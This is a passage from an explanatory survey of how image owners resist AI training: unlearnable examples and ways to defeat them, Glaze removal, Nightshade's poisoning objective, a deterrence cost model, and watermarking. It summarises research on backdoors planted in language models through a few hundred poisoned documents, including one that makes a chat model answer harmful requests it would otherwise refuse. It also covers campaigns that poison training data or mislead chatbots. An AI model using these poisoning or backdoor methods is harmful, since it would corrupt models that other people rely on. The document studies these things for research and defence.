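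The effect can be stronger if the trainer freezes the early layers, a common way to save computation. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. With one kind of pattern, accuracy was 12.41% when they froze the last two of the four blocks and 79.27% when they froze the first two. Training on unaltered pictures with the first two blocks frozen gave 90.54%. In the frozen early layers, the features of an altered picture and its original had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so little of the noise got through. Natural pictures consist mostly of broad, smooth variation, and layers trained on them respond to that. The noise contains relatively more fine detail, and the early layers filter much of it out.

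Computing the noise with a pretrained surrogate helped when the trainer started from exactly the same weights, keeping accuracy at 28%. Accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer started from other pretrained weights, and an owner can't know which ones a trainer will pick.

Both groups then designed new noise. Li and colleagues call theirs BAIT. It uses one pattern per class, chosen to override what the picture shows. To make the "frog" pattern, for example, they add it to pictures of cats and other things and adjust it until a pretrained surrogate model classifies them as frogs. Meanwhile, the surrogate keeps training on correctly labeled pictures that carry their own class's pattern, so the pattern has to work even as the surrogate learns the real content. A pretrained ResNet-18 then trained on BAIT pictures reached 14.40% accuracy, close to guessing.

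Li and colleagues tested BAIT against several standard defenses, including JPEG compression, and it held up until the compression became very heavy. The model's accuracy was 27.48% at a JPEG quality of 20 and 68.08% at 10, compared with 73.95% for unaltered pictures compressed the same way. Li and colleagues discount the result at 10 because such heavy compression visibly spoils the pictures, but a trainer who wants a classifier may not care how the pictures look. None of the defenses was designed specifically for BAIT. BAIT also uses one pattern per class, so a trainer who finds a single original from a class can probably undo that class's pattern, as with Huang's per-class noise.

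Wang and colleagues try to get past the filter by making the noise resemble natural picture content. While they compute the noise, they train the surrogate so that its early layers give an altered picture the same texture statistics as a fixed pretrained model gives the original. They report that this keeps pictures unlearnable even when the trainer freezes early layers, and that it beats earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their method is the best defense so far against pretraining, but trainers have had little time to respond since it appeared in May 2026.

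### Small changes to the weights

A model that scores 10% on clean pictures may have weights close to those of a model that scores much higher. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with Huang's noise, then fine-tuned it on clean pictures while limiting how far the weights could move. Fine-tuning on 5–10% of the clean training set raised accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%.

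Some of that recovery comes from the clean pictures, since 10,000 of them were enough to reach 84.30% accuracy in Huang's experiment. The small change needed in the weights is more worrying for an owner because it suggests that the model had learned useful features from the altered pictures but wasn't using them.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on six kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially as they allowed larger changes to the weights. On ImageNet, two kinds of noise seemed to resist the attack, but these had protected the pictures poorly, so there was less accuracy to recover. They call this kind of protection shallow.

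An owner may also persuade a trainer to remove their pictures' influence from a finished model. The trainer may try to do this without retraining from scratch, for example by fine-tuning the model on the remaining data. Zhang and colleagues found that with a badly chosen learning rate, such fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the original versions of the protected pictures. In that case, complying with the owner's request would undo the protection.

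### What a certificate covers

The protections described so far have been tested, but none comes with a guarantee. Wang and colleagues looked for an upper limit on a protected dataset's true learnability, which they define as the best accuracy on ordinary pictures that any model trained on it, by any method, can achieve. Nobody can compute true learnability, because that would mean searching every possible set of weights, so they compute a limit that covers only some of those sets.

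The owner first trains a surrogate on the protected pictures. Then the owner makes many copies of it, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's weights, and measures how accurate each copy is on clean pictures. The limit, called the certified (q, η)-learnability, is the accuracy that a share q̄ of the copies do not exceed, where

q̄ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a trainer's weights lie within a distance η of the surrogate's, adding the same kind of random noise to them produces a model that is no more accurate than this limit with probability at least q. For q = 0.9 and η equal to σ, q̄ is about 0.989, so the limit is the accuracy that only about 1 in 90 copies exceed. If η is twice σ, q̄ is about 0.9995. Covering a larger region therefore raises the limit, because it depends on rarer, more accurate copies.

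The certificate applies to any weights within η of the surrogate's, however the trainer reached them. It therefore covers the fine-tuning attack within that distance, but not trainers whose weights end up further away. Wang and colleagues say that almost all real trainers belong to the wider group whose weights are unrestricted, and that their own goal is to bring more of these trainers inside the certified region. Even the same network trained from a different random start can end up far from the surrogate, and a network with another design has no comparable weights.

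Wang and colleagues also made noise that lowers the certified limit, by up to 18.9% on ImageNet compared with earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues tested this noise on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 trained on it reached 2.52% accuracy, barely above guessing, but ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, reached 23.72%, about half the 45.53% it reaches on unaltered pictures. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the certificate, warn that the certified limit can be far below the accuracy a trainer can achieve, and that nobody knows how to steer a trainer's weights into the certified region without controlling the training. An owner can use the certificate to compare two kinds of noise, but it does not limit what a stranger can do with the pictures.

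### Copying a style despite Glaze

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on works by five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected 18 pictures by each artist, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and, separately, on the unprotected originals. They generated pictures from both models using the same ten prompts and asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare them. Some workers judged which picture had better quality, and others judged which better matched the artist's style. Workers would prefer the picture from the model trained on protected art about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

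With Glaze, raters preferred the imitations made from protected art 30% of the time, even though Hönig and colleagues had not tried to remove the protection. From the Glaze team's results, Hönig and colleagues calculate that the figure should have been at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning, since they used a standard public script and the Glaze team used a different one. Artists can't control which script a copier uses.

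The most effective removal method was noisy upscaling. The copier adds a little random noise to each picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a model that turns small or noisy pictures into large, clean ones. The Glaze team had tested upscaling with JPEG compression instead of random noise and found that Glaze resisted it. That version failed because the upscaler was trained to remove random noise and made the JPEG artifacts worse. With random noise, the median across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

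A copier can also try four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. For most of the artists, the copies chosen this way from Glaze-protected art were as good as copies from unprotected art, although the comparison favors the copier because it sets the best of four tries against a single try.

The judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues approached some artists, but most were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed flaws that the workers missed, as they did in the Glaze team's own study, but the workers are closer to the customers an artist could lose. The study also covered only ten artists, and the protection varied a lot between them. It held up best for artists whose style the model copied badly anyway. The tools don't show how vulnerable an artist is, so artists can't know beforehand how well the protection will work for them.

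The Glaze team had already answered an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), objecting that its evaluation relied on automated scores and that the method did little against the protection of contemporary artists' work. Neither objection applies to the new study, which used human judges and included contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues showed the team their results before publication, and the team released Glaze 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team also reported that noisy upscaling loses detail and so lowers picture quality. *GLEAN* describes another removal method, trained on pictures protected with version 2.1, and reports promising results.

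LightShed, a removal method from 2025, exploits the fact that anyone can run these tools. Its designers use them to make pairs of pictures, with and without protection, and train a network to reconstruct only the difference. Given a new picture, the network produces a map of the protective change it finds. The copier uses the amount of information in the map to judge whether the picture is protected and, if it is, subtracts the map to get a cleaned picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the method also works on combinations of tools, and attributes its success to the regularity of the changes that current tools make. Less predictable changes might be harder to undo in this way, and the paper experiments with tools that make them.

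Copiers may not need a specialized method to remove protection from pictures. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that FLUX, a general-purpose image model, did this better than INSIGHT, a specialized attack guided by unprotected pictures. Glaze's designers could build version 2.1 to resist particular methods, but general image models will keep improving for reasons unrelated to Glaze, and older protected pictures will be exposed to each new model.

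### What an owner can still claim

As of 2026, nobody has shown a protection that holds against trainers who choose their method after seeing it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current protections do not reliably prevent unauthorized learning. The newest protective noise does resist ordinary pretrained models, which defeated most earlier kinds without any effort by the trainer.

Protection makes pictures harder to train on, but how much harder depends on the trainer. Full staged training took about five times as long as ordinary training in Dang's experiments, while converting pictures to grayscale takes almost no effort. Somebody who collects pictures from millions of sites also has to find the protected ones first. *Nightshade* (2023), which presents the Glaze team's tool for damaging image generators, points out that any filter has to work on millions or billions of pictures. It adds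 that a trainer who detects such pictures and leaves them out has done what the owner wanted. That helps a photographer who only wants to be left out of a dataset, but not an illustrator whose copier wants that illustrator's work in particular, since cleaning 20 pictures takes little effort.

The owner can also say that the protection works against trainers who don't check for it, if they train roughly as its designers expected. The 30% result for Glaze came from a copier who also didn't check, but used a different script. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust the tools will post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Artists would do better to post only what they would be willing to post unprotected, and treat the protection as a bonus.

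## Poisoning meant to deter unlicensed use

A trainer who accidentally scrapes unlearnable pictures along with clean ones loses almost nothing, because the model still learns from the clean ones. Someone who wants a particular photographer's work might pay for clean copies, but a company that collects billions of pictures can include the altered ones without noticing or asking anyone's permission.

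Deterrent poisoning is meant to give companies a reason to ask the owner's permission before training on their pictures. The owner alters the pictures so that training on them makes the model worse, including at things it learned from other people's pictures. The damage has to be large enough to matter, and the poisoned pictures have to be hard to filter out. Trainers also have to know about the poison before they scrape, or it can't affect their decision. The owner therefore wants to publicize the poisoning in general but keep secret which pictures carry it.

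### How Nightshade works

The Glaze team built Nightshade to deter unlicensed use. Glaze disrupts only a copier's own fine-tuned model, whereas Nightshade targets the shared base model. Nightshade images therefore have to change what that model draws even though they are a tiny share of its training set.

An image generator learns what "dog" means from pictures whose captions mention dogs. The simplest way to poison the word is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. *Nightshade* tested this on 121 objects and art styles, using a model trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures. On average, 2,260 of those pictures related to the targeted concept. With 500 mislabeled pictures added to the model's training data, human raters found that 82% of the pictures it generated did not show what the prompt asked for. With 1,000, the figure was 98%.

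Trainers can detect this kind of poisoning by checking whether each picture matches its caption. LAION already does this, and a filter of that kind found 89% of the mislabeled pictures while wrongly flagging 10% of normal ones.

Nightshade gets past such filters by using real dog pictures with real dog captions. It starts from a pool of ordinary captioned pictures and ranks the captions by how closely they match the word "dog", using the text encoder of an existing generator. It picks at random among the top 5,000, so that a trainer can't repeat the selection. Then it has the generator draw "a photo of a cat" many times, which gives a set of very typical cats. Finally, it pairs each dog picture x with one of these cats, a, and looks for a small change δ that gives the dog the features of the cat:

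min over δ of |F(x + δ) − F(a)|² + α × max(|δ| − p, 0).

F is the generator's feature extractor, and |δ| measures the visible change, as in Glaze. The second term is zero as long as the change stays below the limit p, and α sets how heavily a larger change counts. The team set p to 0.07, compared with 0.05 in Glaze's main experiments. Processing one picture took 94 seconds on a graphics card. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but a generator that trains on the picture gets features close to a cat's with that caption.

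Glaze does something similar with styles, but its method needed 800 pictures for this job, about as many as plain mislabeling. Nightshade needs about 100 because its pictures all change the model's weights in the same direction. Ordinary dog pictures differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so their corrections to the weights partly cancel out. Nightshade reduces this cancellation by combining captions that are narrowly about dogs with the features of near-identical cats.

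### How many pictures it takes

A huge training set can still contain few pictures of any one thing, which the team call concept sparsity. They counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned pictures that many model developers use for training. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total.

The team tested Nightshade on the model they had trained from scratch and on three existing generators (including Stable Diffusion XL) that they trained further on 100,000 new pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures, a classifier judged that 70–80% of the generated pictures of the poisoned concept showed something else, compared with under 8% without poison. With 200, the figure was over 84%. Many of the generated pictures that the classifier accepted were also flawed, such as a dog with six legs. With 50 poisoned pictures, raters considered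 only 20% of the accepted ones usable.

There was fairly little clean data to counteract those 50 or 200 pictures. The generators had originally trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept, but the new training added only 100,000 pictures of all kinds. A word like "dog", which appears in about 0.1% of captions, would be in the captions of about 100 of them.

The model trained from scratch is a better guide to how many poisoned pictures a larger training set would require. The number needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of that number. If that ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "alien" would take about 1,400 pictures, and poisoning "portrait" nearly 400,000. A few artists could make 1,400 between them. Making 400,000 would require mass participation, though the team counted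 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days.

The trainer can't avoid the damage by rewording the prompt, because it spreads to related words. The team measured how far other concepts were from the poisoned one in the model's text features, and how often the model drew each one incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of incorrect images from Stable Diffusion XL.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
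|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85 | 96 | 97 |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 94 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 79 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Poisoning "dog" also corrupts a model's output for "puppy" and "husky", while its error rate on distant concepts stays the same as a clean model's. The damage can also reach concepts that are related in meaning but not close by this distance measure. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" corrupted the output for prompts for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist.

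The team also poisoned 250 concepts at once, using 100 pictures for each. Stable Diffusion XL then got worse at everything, including prompts the team had not targeted. Its picture quality score, on which lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, while a model that outputs random noise scores 49.4. This is the paper's most alarming result but also its least realistic, because the 25,000 poisoned pictures made up about a fifth of the data in that round of training. Owners could not reach that share in a scrape of hundreds of millions of pictures. Poisoning a single uncommon concept is a more plausible threat.

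A model trained on 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on an additional 200,000 clean ones.

Filtering worked badly in the team's tests, even though they assumed a trainer who knows how Nightshade works. Discarding the pictures with the highest loss removed 47% of the poisoned ones and 10% of the clean ones. That left 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than enough for the attack to work. The caption filter that had caught 89% of the mislabeled pictures caught only 47% of the poisoned ones. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one hardly helped, because the captioning program also identified the poisoned dog pictures as dogs.

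The 2023 tests did not include a filter built specifically for Nightshade. A detector trained the way LightShed was might catch more, so the results are probably the best case for the owner.

### The trainer's choice

Nightshade's developers hope it will push trainers and owners to negotiate licences. One of them, Ben Zhao, sees it as a more aggressive form of copyright protection that makes training on unlicensed work too risky, according to Communications of the ACM.

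Whether the risk is too high depends on the trainer's other options. The following example uses made-up numbers and is not from the Nightshade paper. Let V be what the trainer gains from the data, L the price of a licence, P the probability that the poison works, D the damage if it does, and C the cost of cleaning the data well enough to remove the poison. Suppose V is 10, L is 4 and the expected damage P·D is 10. The table shows the trainer's net gain.

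| Choice | Result | If C = 1 | If C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape and accept the damage | V − P·D | 0 | 0 |
| Scrape and clean | V − C | 9 | 4 |
| Buy a licence | V − L | 6 | 6 |
| Do without the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If cleaning costs 1, the trainer scrapes, cleans and keeps 9. If it costs 6, the trainer buys the licence. A trainer who scrapes loses the smaller of P·D and C, because they can choose between the damage and the cleaning. A trainer who doesn't scrape loses the smaller of V and L, because they can give up the data or pay for it. The poison deters scraping only if

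min(P·D, C) > min(V, L).

A stronger poison does not deter a trainer who can clean the data cheaply. If cleaning costs 1 (C = 1), the owner could raise the expected damage from 10 to 1,000, and the trainer would still clean the data and gain 9.

The condition also depends on the owner offering a licence. If the owner doesn't, the trainer can only scrape the data or do without it, and doing without it is worth 0. With C at 6, scraping and cleaning leaves 4, so the trainer scrapes. An artist who would never license their work to an AI company therefore needs a much stronger deterrent than one who would, because the poison has to cost the trainer more than the data is worth.

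The damage is limited if the trainer tests the model before releasing it. A trainer who finds that the model draws cats when asked for dogs can go back to an earlier version, which the Nightshade team consider almost the only remedy. The trainer then loses the wasted training and the time it took. The team put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, which would hurt a start-up but not a large company.

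Poisoning is probably weakest as a deterrent against trainers who clean their data. A trainer can build one filter and run it on everything, so the work per picture falls as the scrape grows, and trainers can share the filter. The Nightshade team had started talks with companies that wanted to use the tool on their own work, but they give no example of a trainer who bought a licence because of it.

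### What 250 documents can do

People who want to poison language models often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). In this study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute report that a bigger training set mostly doesn't dilute poison.

In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each document began normally, continued with a fixed trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

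Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. They measured the effect by how improbable the model's output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale means noticeably worse text, and every model trained with 250 poisoned documents ended up above 200.

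The pattern held for other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed.

A trainer can therefore no longer rely on size alone, as a researcher told Nolan (2025). In the cost model, the study raises P, the chance that a handful of documents has some effect. It has much less bearing on D, because Souly and colleagues wanted the backdoor to leave the model otherwise intact. In their fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. A user who never types the trigger sees no damage, so the trainer has little to fear unless somebody exploits the backdoor.

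The result also may not carry over to attacks meant to make a model worse in general. A made-up trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so almost no clean documents counteract the poisoned ones. The word "dog" does occur in clean data, which is presumably why Nightshade needed more poison when there were more clean images of dogs. Someone who wants a model to write worse code in general has to outweigh all the working code it trains on, and 250 documents are unlikely to be enough.

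Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, when a trainer turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the trainer inspects the data and the model. It adds that attackers have more trouble getting their pages into a training set than making enough of them.

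### Poison Fountain and ShieldFont

Poison Fountain started in January 2026. It asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to an endless supply of faulty data, mostly buggy computer code (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are behind it, some of them employees of large American AI companies, and traces the idea to the October 2025 study. Unlike buggy code, however, the study's backdoors had triggers.

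The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the group intends "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A company that paid every programmer for a licence to their code would still be a target, and could satisfy the group only by ending its AI development. In the cost model, this is the case where no licence is on sale, so poisoning deters the trainer only if it costs them more than the data is worth. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model, and leaves open whether many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the faulty data.

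ShieldFont is a free web font that got wide attention in July 2026. According to Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio of the design studio S&A made it with the Copenhagen type foundry Playtype and launched it in October 2025. The source code of a protected page contains some wrong words, which the font displays as the right ones, so readers see the original text while a crawler that copies the source code gets nonsense. ShieldFont's *Live demo* is a made-up blog post whose hidden version has the blogger explain "why I beefed microwaving that".

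In *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, Foley (2026) presents ShieldFont as a way to pollute unauthorized training. In ShieldFont's own, milder description, AI training is supposed to get "a stale copy". This withholds the writing from the trainer, which is closer to the goal of unlearnable examples. A trainer with one garbled essay has lost that essay and gained a page of junk, which the web already has plenty of.

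The demo shows that the swap works, but it doesn't test the effect on a model trained on the result. It also lists what a crawler could use to recognize a protected page, so a trainer could leave such pages out.

The font has drawbacks for both writers and readers. People who use a screen reader, their own fonts or a translation program first have to uncover the text, which requires JavaScript. Dobler (2026) warns in *ShieldFont* that the font also hurts writers in search engines, which read the same source code as the scrapers.

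RMIT, an Australian university, has since released a similar tool called Sans AI. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found that two of its three options don't use a font. They rewrite the text before the user posts it, and in one example the scraper received the words spelled backwards. A trainer who noticed could easily undo that.

Other campaigns have affected what chatbots tell people. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group for data poisoning, founded in January 2026, has 46,000 followers, and that similar groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who made up a ranking of hot-dog-eating tech reporters and put himself first. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours.

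Despite the title, this happened too fast to be the result of training. The chatbots must have found the page through a web search and repeated it. Such tricks show that it is easy to mislead a chatbot's users, but they don't change the model, and the effect ends once the page is deleted and search engines drop it from their results.

### Who bears the damage

The trainer decides whether to scrape, but most of the people affected by the damage had no part in that decision. Nightshade changes a base model for everyone who uses it. A user who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat loses a minute, but one who runs faulty code from a sabotaged model, or believes a false report of a death, may lose much more. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls this a huge risk of collateral damage.

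The damage can also reach trainers who have paid for their data. Companies such as NovelAI continue training a public model on their own pictures. If the public model was trained on poisoned pictures, their models will be damaged too, even if they hold a licence for everything they added. Poisoning can also harm other artists. Prompts with Michael Whelan's name stopped working properly after the team poisoned "fantasy art". If an artist in that position had licensed their work to the trainer, another artist's poison would still spoil the trainer's product.

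An artist who poisons their pictures spends computing time and posts slightly worse work, but other owners share the benefit. If the threat works, trainers will start asking permission from everyone, including artists who never poisoned anything, so each artist has a reason to leave the work to others. This is a serious problem because a concept with many clean pictures takes thousands of poisoned ones to corrupt. The Nightshade paper suggests that owners coordinate, with Disney poisoning "Cinderella" on its own and "Mermaid" jointly with others. That is realistic for a few large companies but harder for thousands of illustrators.

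The legal risk is hard to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids knowingly transmitting information and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. It is unclear whether that covers a picture that the trainer's crawler downloaded from the owner's own website. Intent matters under this law, so an illustrator who protects their own work and openly refuses permission for training is probably safer than a group that announces on its website that it wants to do damage.

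### Poisoning as protest

Defenders of poisoning point out that owners have few other options. Opt-out lists and robots.txt, a file used to request that crawlers stay away, work only if the trainer respects them. The Dieline's *ShieldFont is a Typeface That Poisons AI Crawlers* argues that publishing something, even for free, doesn't give anyone a licence to copy it and profit from it. On this view, a trainer who ignores an owner's refusal accepts the risk of collecting poisoned data.

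The idea predates the current image generators. In 2021, researchers at Northwestern University, including Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li, proposed that the public use its data as a bargaining chip, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021). In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data, which deprives companies of useful training data, as unlearnable examples do. In data poisoning, they contribute meaningless or harmful data. One existing example was AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every ad so that Google can't tell what the user likes.

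An article in Stuff (2026) places data poisoning in the tradition of Rosa Parks and the Alabama bus boycott, and of workers who sabotaged their employers by breaking farm machinery or putting salt in hotel sugar bowls. The comparison with Parks is weak because she broke the rule in public, while poisoners usually hide what they have done. The salt is a better comparison, partly because it affected the hotel's guests, much as poisoned data can affect people who use a model but did not build it.

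Thomson compares poisoning to the make-up that artists designed to confuse face recognition, and sees poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. But the make-up hides only its wearer, so it is a better analogy for unlearnable examples than for Nightshade.

In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that any of this amounts to resistance. Artists have to know about the tools and apply them one by one, while AI companies keep improving their defenses. He thinks an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes, and that protecting individual pictures falls far short of that.

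That objection is fair if poisoning is meant to stop AI companies, but a protest can also work by making a grievance visible, as the 250,000 downloads in five days did. An illustrator who poisons their own pictures exposes strangers to little more than badly drawn images. Spreading faulty code or false news is much harder to justify, because it can harm people who rely on it and never scraped anything.

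## Marking images so that their use can be proved

Owners who expect others to train on their images without permission can mark the images before release and later test a suspected model for the mark. An ordinary invisible watermark won't work for this. Software can find its faint pattern in a copy of the image, but a trained classifier consists of weights, and training changes those only in ways that lower the loss. A pattern that appears on both birds and trucks doesn't help to tell them apart, so the model learns to ignore it, as Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) point out in *Radioactive data*. The mark therefore has to help the model predict the label, but only slightly, so that the model ends up about as accurate as it would have been without it. The noise in unlearnable examples also helps predict the label, but so much that the model learns little else.

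Wrong labels would also leave a trace, but a trainer could notice them by looking at the model's mistakes, or remove them by relabeling the images. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore do not change the labels.

### Radioactive data

The name comes from the radioactive markers used in medicine. The method depends on how a classifier reaches its answer. A feature extractor φ turns the picture x into a list of numbers called features, 512 of them in a ResNet-18. For each class, the last layer has a list of weights w of the same length. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the classifier picks the class with the highest total. Both lists can be treated as directions in a 512-dimensional space, and training turns each class's w toward the features of the pictures in that class.

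For each class, the owner draws a random direction u in this space. These directions are the key. Using a surrogate model's feature extractor, the owner then looks for an altered picture x′ that minimizes

−(φ(x′) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁ |x′ − x| + λ₂ |φ(x′) − φ(x)|,

with a fixed limit on the change to any color value. The first term rewards moving the picture's features along u. The other two penalize visible changes and large changes to the features, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these count. Trainers usually crop and resize pictures at random, so the owner averages over many random crops during the search.

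If a trainer uses the marked pictures, w turns slightly toward u. The owner measures this with the cosine between the two.

The p-value works as in the coin-toss example. If the trainer never used the marked pictures, w cannot depend on the random u. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at a right angle to any given one, so the cosine between w and u averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The chance of a cosine of 0.1 or more is therefore about 1%, and the chance of 0.2 or more is about 3 in a million. These probabilities hold for any model trained without the marked pictures, whatever the training method, but only if the owner tests only the key fixed before release. An owner who drew 1,000 new keys afterwards and reported the best result would get a p-value of about 0.001 from almost any model.

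Most trainers train their own network instead of using the owner's surrogate, and its 512 features need not match the surrogate's. They could be the same features in a different order, for example. The owner therefore runs unmarked pictures through both networks, fits a linear map between the two sets of features, and uses it to translate the classifier's weights into the surrogate's space. The key is also independent of this map, so the p-value remains valid.

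Finally, the owner combines the p-values of all the classes with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

Z = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

If a model was not trained on the marked images, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the p-values for its classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.3 for one class is not significant evidence that the model was trained on the marked images. But if each of 1,000 classes gave 0.3, the combined p-value would be below one in a billion.

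### How many marked pictures it takes

Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the pictures marked, or about 13 per class, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. Marking the pictures changed its accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, which is also how much accuracy varies between training runs. On two public models that had never trained on marked pictures, the test gave unremarkable p-values of 15% and 51%.

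The result depends on how the trainer works. When the trainer always cropped pictures at the center, marking 1% of them gave a p-value of about 0.22, which is weak evidence. Random cropping strengthened the mark, perhaps because the network treats the crops as different pictures although the mark shifts all their features the same way. The owner made the marks with a ResNet-18 surrogate, but they also worked on other networks. With 1% marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50 and 0.007 for VGG-16, the weakest result of the three networks tested. When the surrogate had trained on ImageNet and the owner's pictures came from Places205, a collection of scenes, the owner had to mark 10% of the pictures to get a p-value below 0.001.

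One percent of a dataset is a lot for a single owner to hold. Even Evox's car photos would be a far smaller share of a dataset the size of LAION's. An owner who holds most of one class is better placed, as with unlearnable examples, but would have only one cosine to test instead of 1,000. The method is also designed for classifiers, while Evox is suing companies that make image generators.

All of these tests require the model's weights. With black-box access, the owner can check whether the model's loss is lower on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training set was marked. The owner can also train a copy on the suspect model's answers (distillation) and test the copy's weights. This gave a p-value below 0.001 when 2% of the training set was marked and about 0.03 when 1% was marked. Distillation takes many queries, and the service has to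 return the probability of every class.

Distillation can pass a mark from one model to another, so a low p-value means that marked copies influenced the model, possibly through somebody else's model. A high p-value doesn't rule out that the trainer used the pictures, because the trainer may have used too few marked ones or downloaded the originals before the owner marked them. Marking doesn't stop a trainer from using the pictures or make them less useful for training, but it gives the owner evidence for a claim.

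### Backdoors as ownership marks

Many later marks are backdoors like the ones Souly and colleagues trained into language models, but with a small pattern as the trigger. The owner adds the pattern to some of the pictures and labels them all "cat", for example. Later, the owner adds it to pictures of other things and checks whether the model calls them cats. An attacker would use the same technique to sabotage a model. It is convenient for proof because the owner needs only black-box access to the model.

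Sablayrolles and colleagues tried a version that kept the correct labels. They blended a pattern of random noise into pictures of one ImageNet class, and the trained model was more confident on pictures with the pattern about 90% of the time. But the pattern was visible, and because any other random noise had the same effect, a positive test could not show that the model had trained on pictures with the owner's pattern.

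Backdoor tests often come with p-values, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that the usual null hypothesis assumes the trigger changes the answers of an innocent model, one not trained on the marked images, by less than some threshold, which nobody has proved. A bright patch in the corner of a picture can confuse a model that has never trained on one. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which proposes marks for individual people's pictures, reports that an earlier marking method had far more false positives than estimated. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) demonstrates that triggers can also be counterfeited.

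Backdoors can also harm people who use the data with permission, because anyone who learns the trigger can make the model give wrong answers, whether or not it is licensed. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, measure the harm as the share of the owner's test pictures that the marked model gets wrong. Some designers reduce the danger by scattering the wrong answers over many classes, so that an attacker can't choose the result. Guo and colleagues object that the model still makes mistakes it otherwise wouldn't. Researchers still design backdoor marks, even for medical images, as in *X-Mark* (2026).

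### Marks meant to be harmless

Guo and colleagues mark a dataset so that training on it gives a model an ability instead of a weakness. They look for a way of transforming pictures that leaves them showing the same things but makes ordinary models misclassify them. They then alter some of the published pictures almost invisibly, keeping the labels correct, so that a model trained on them learns to classify transformed pictures. The owner tests a suspect model by checking whether it correctly classifies transformed pictures that an ordinary model would get wrong.

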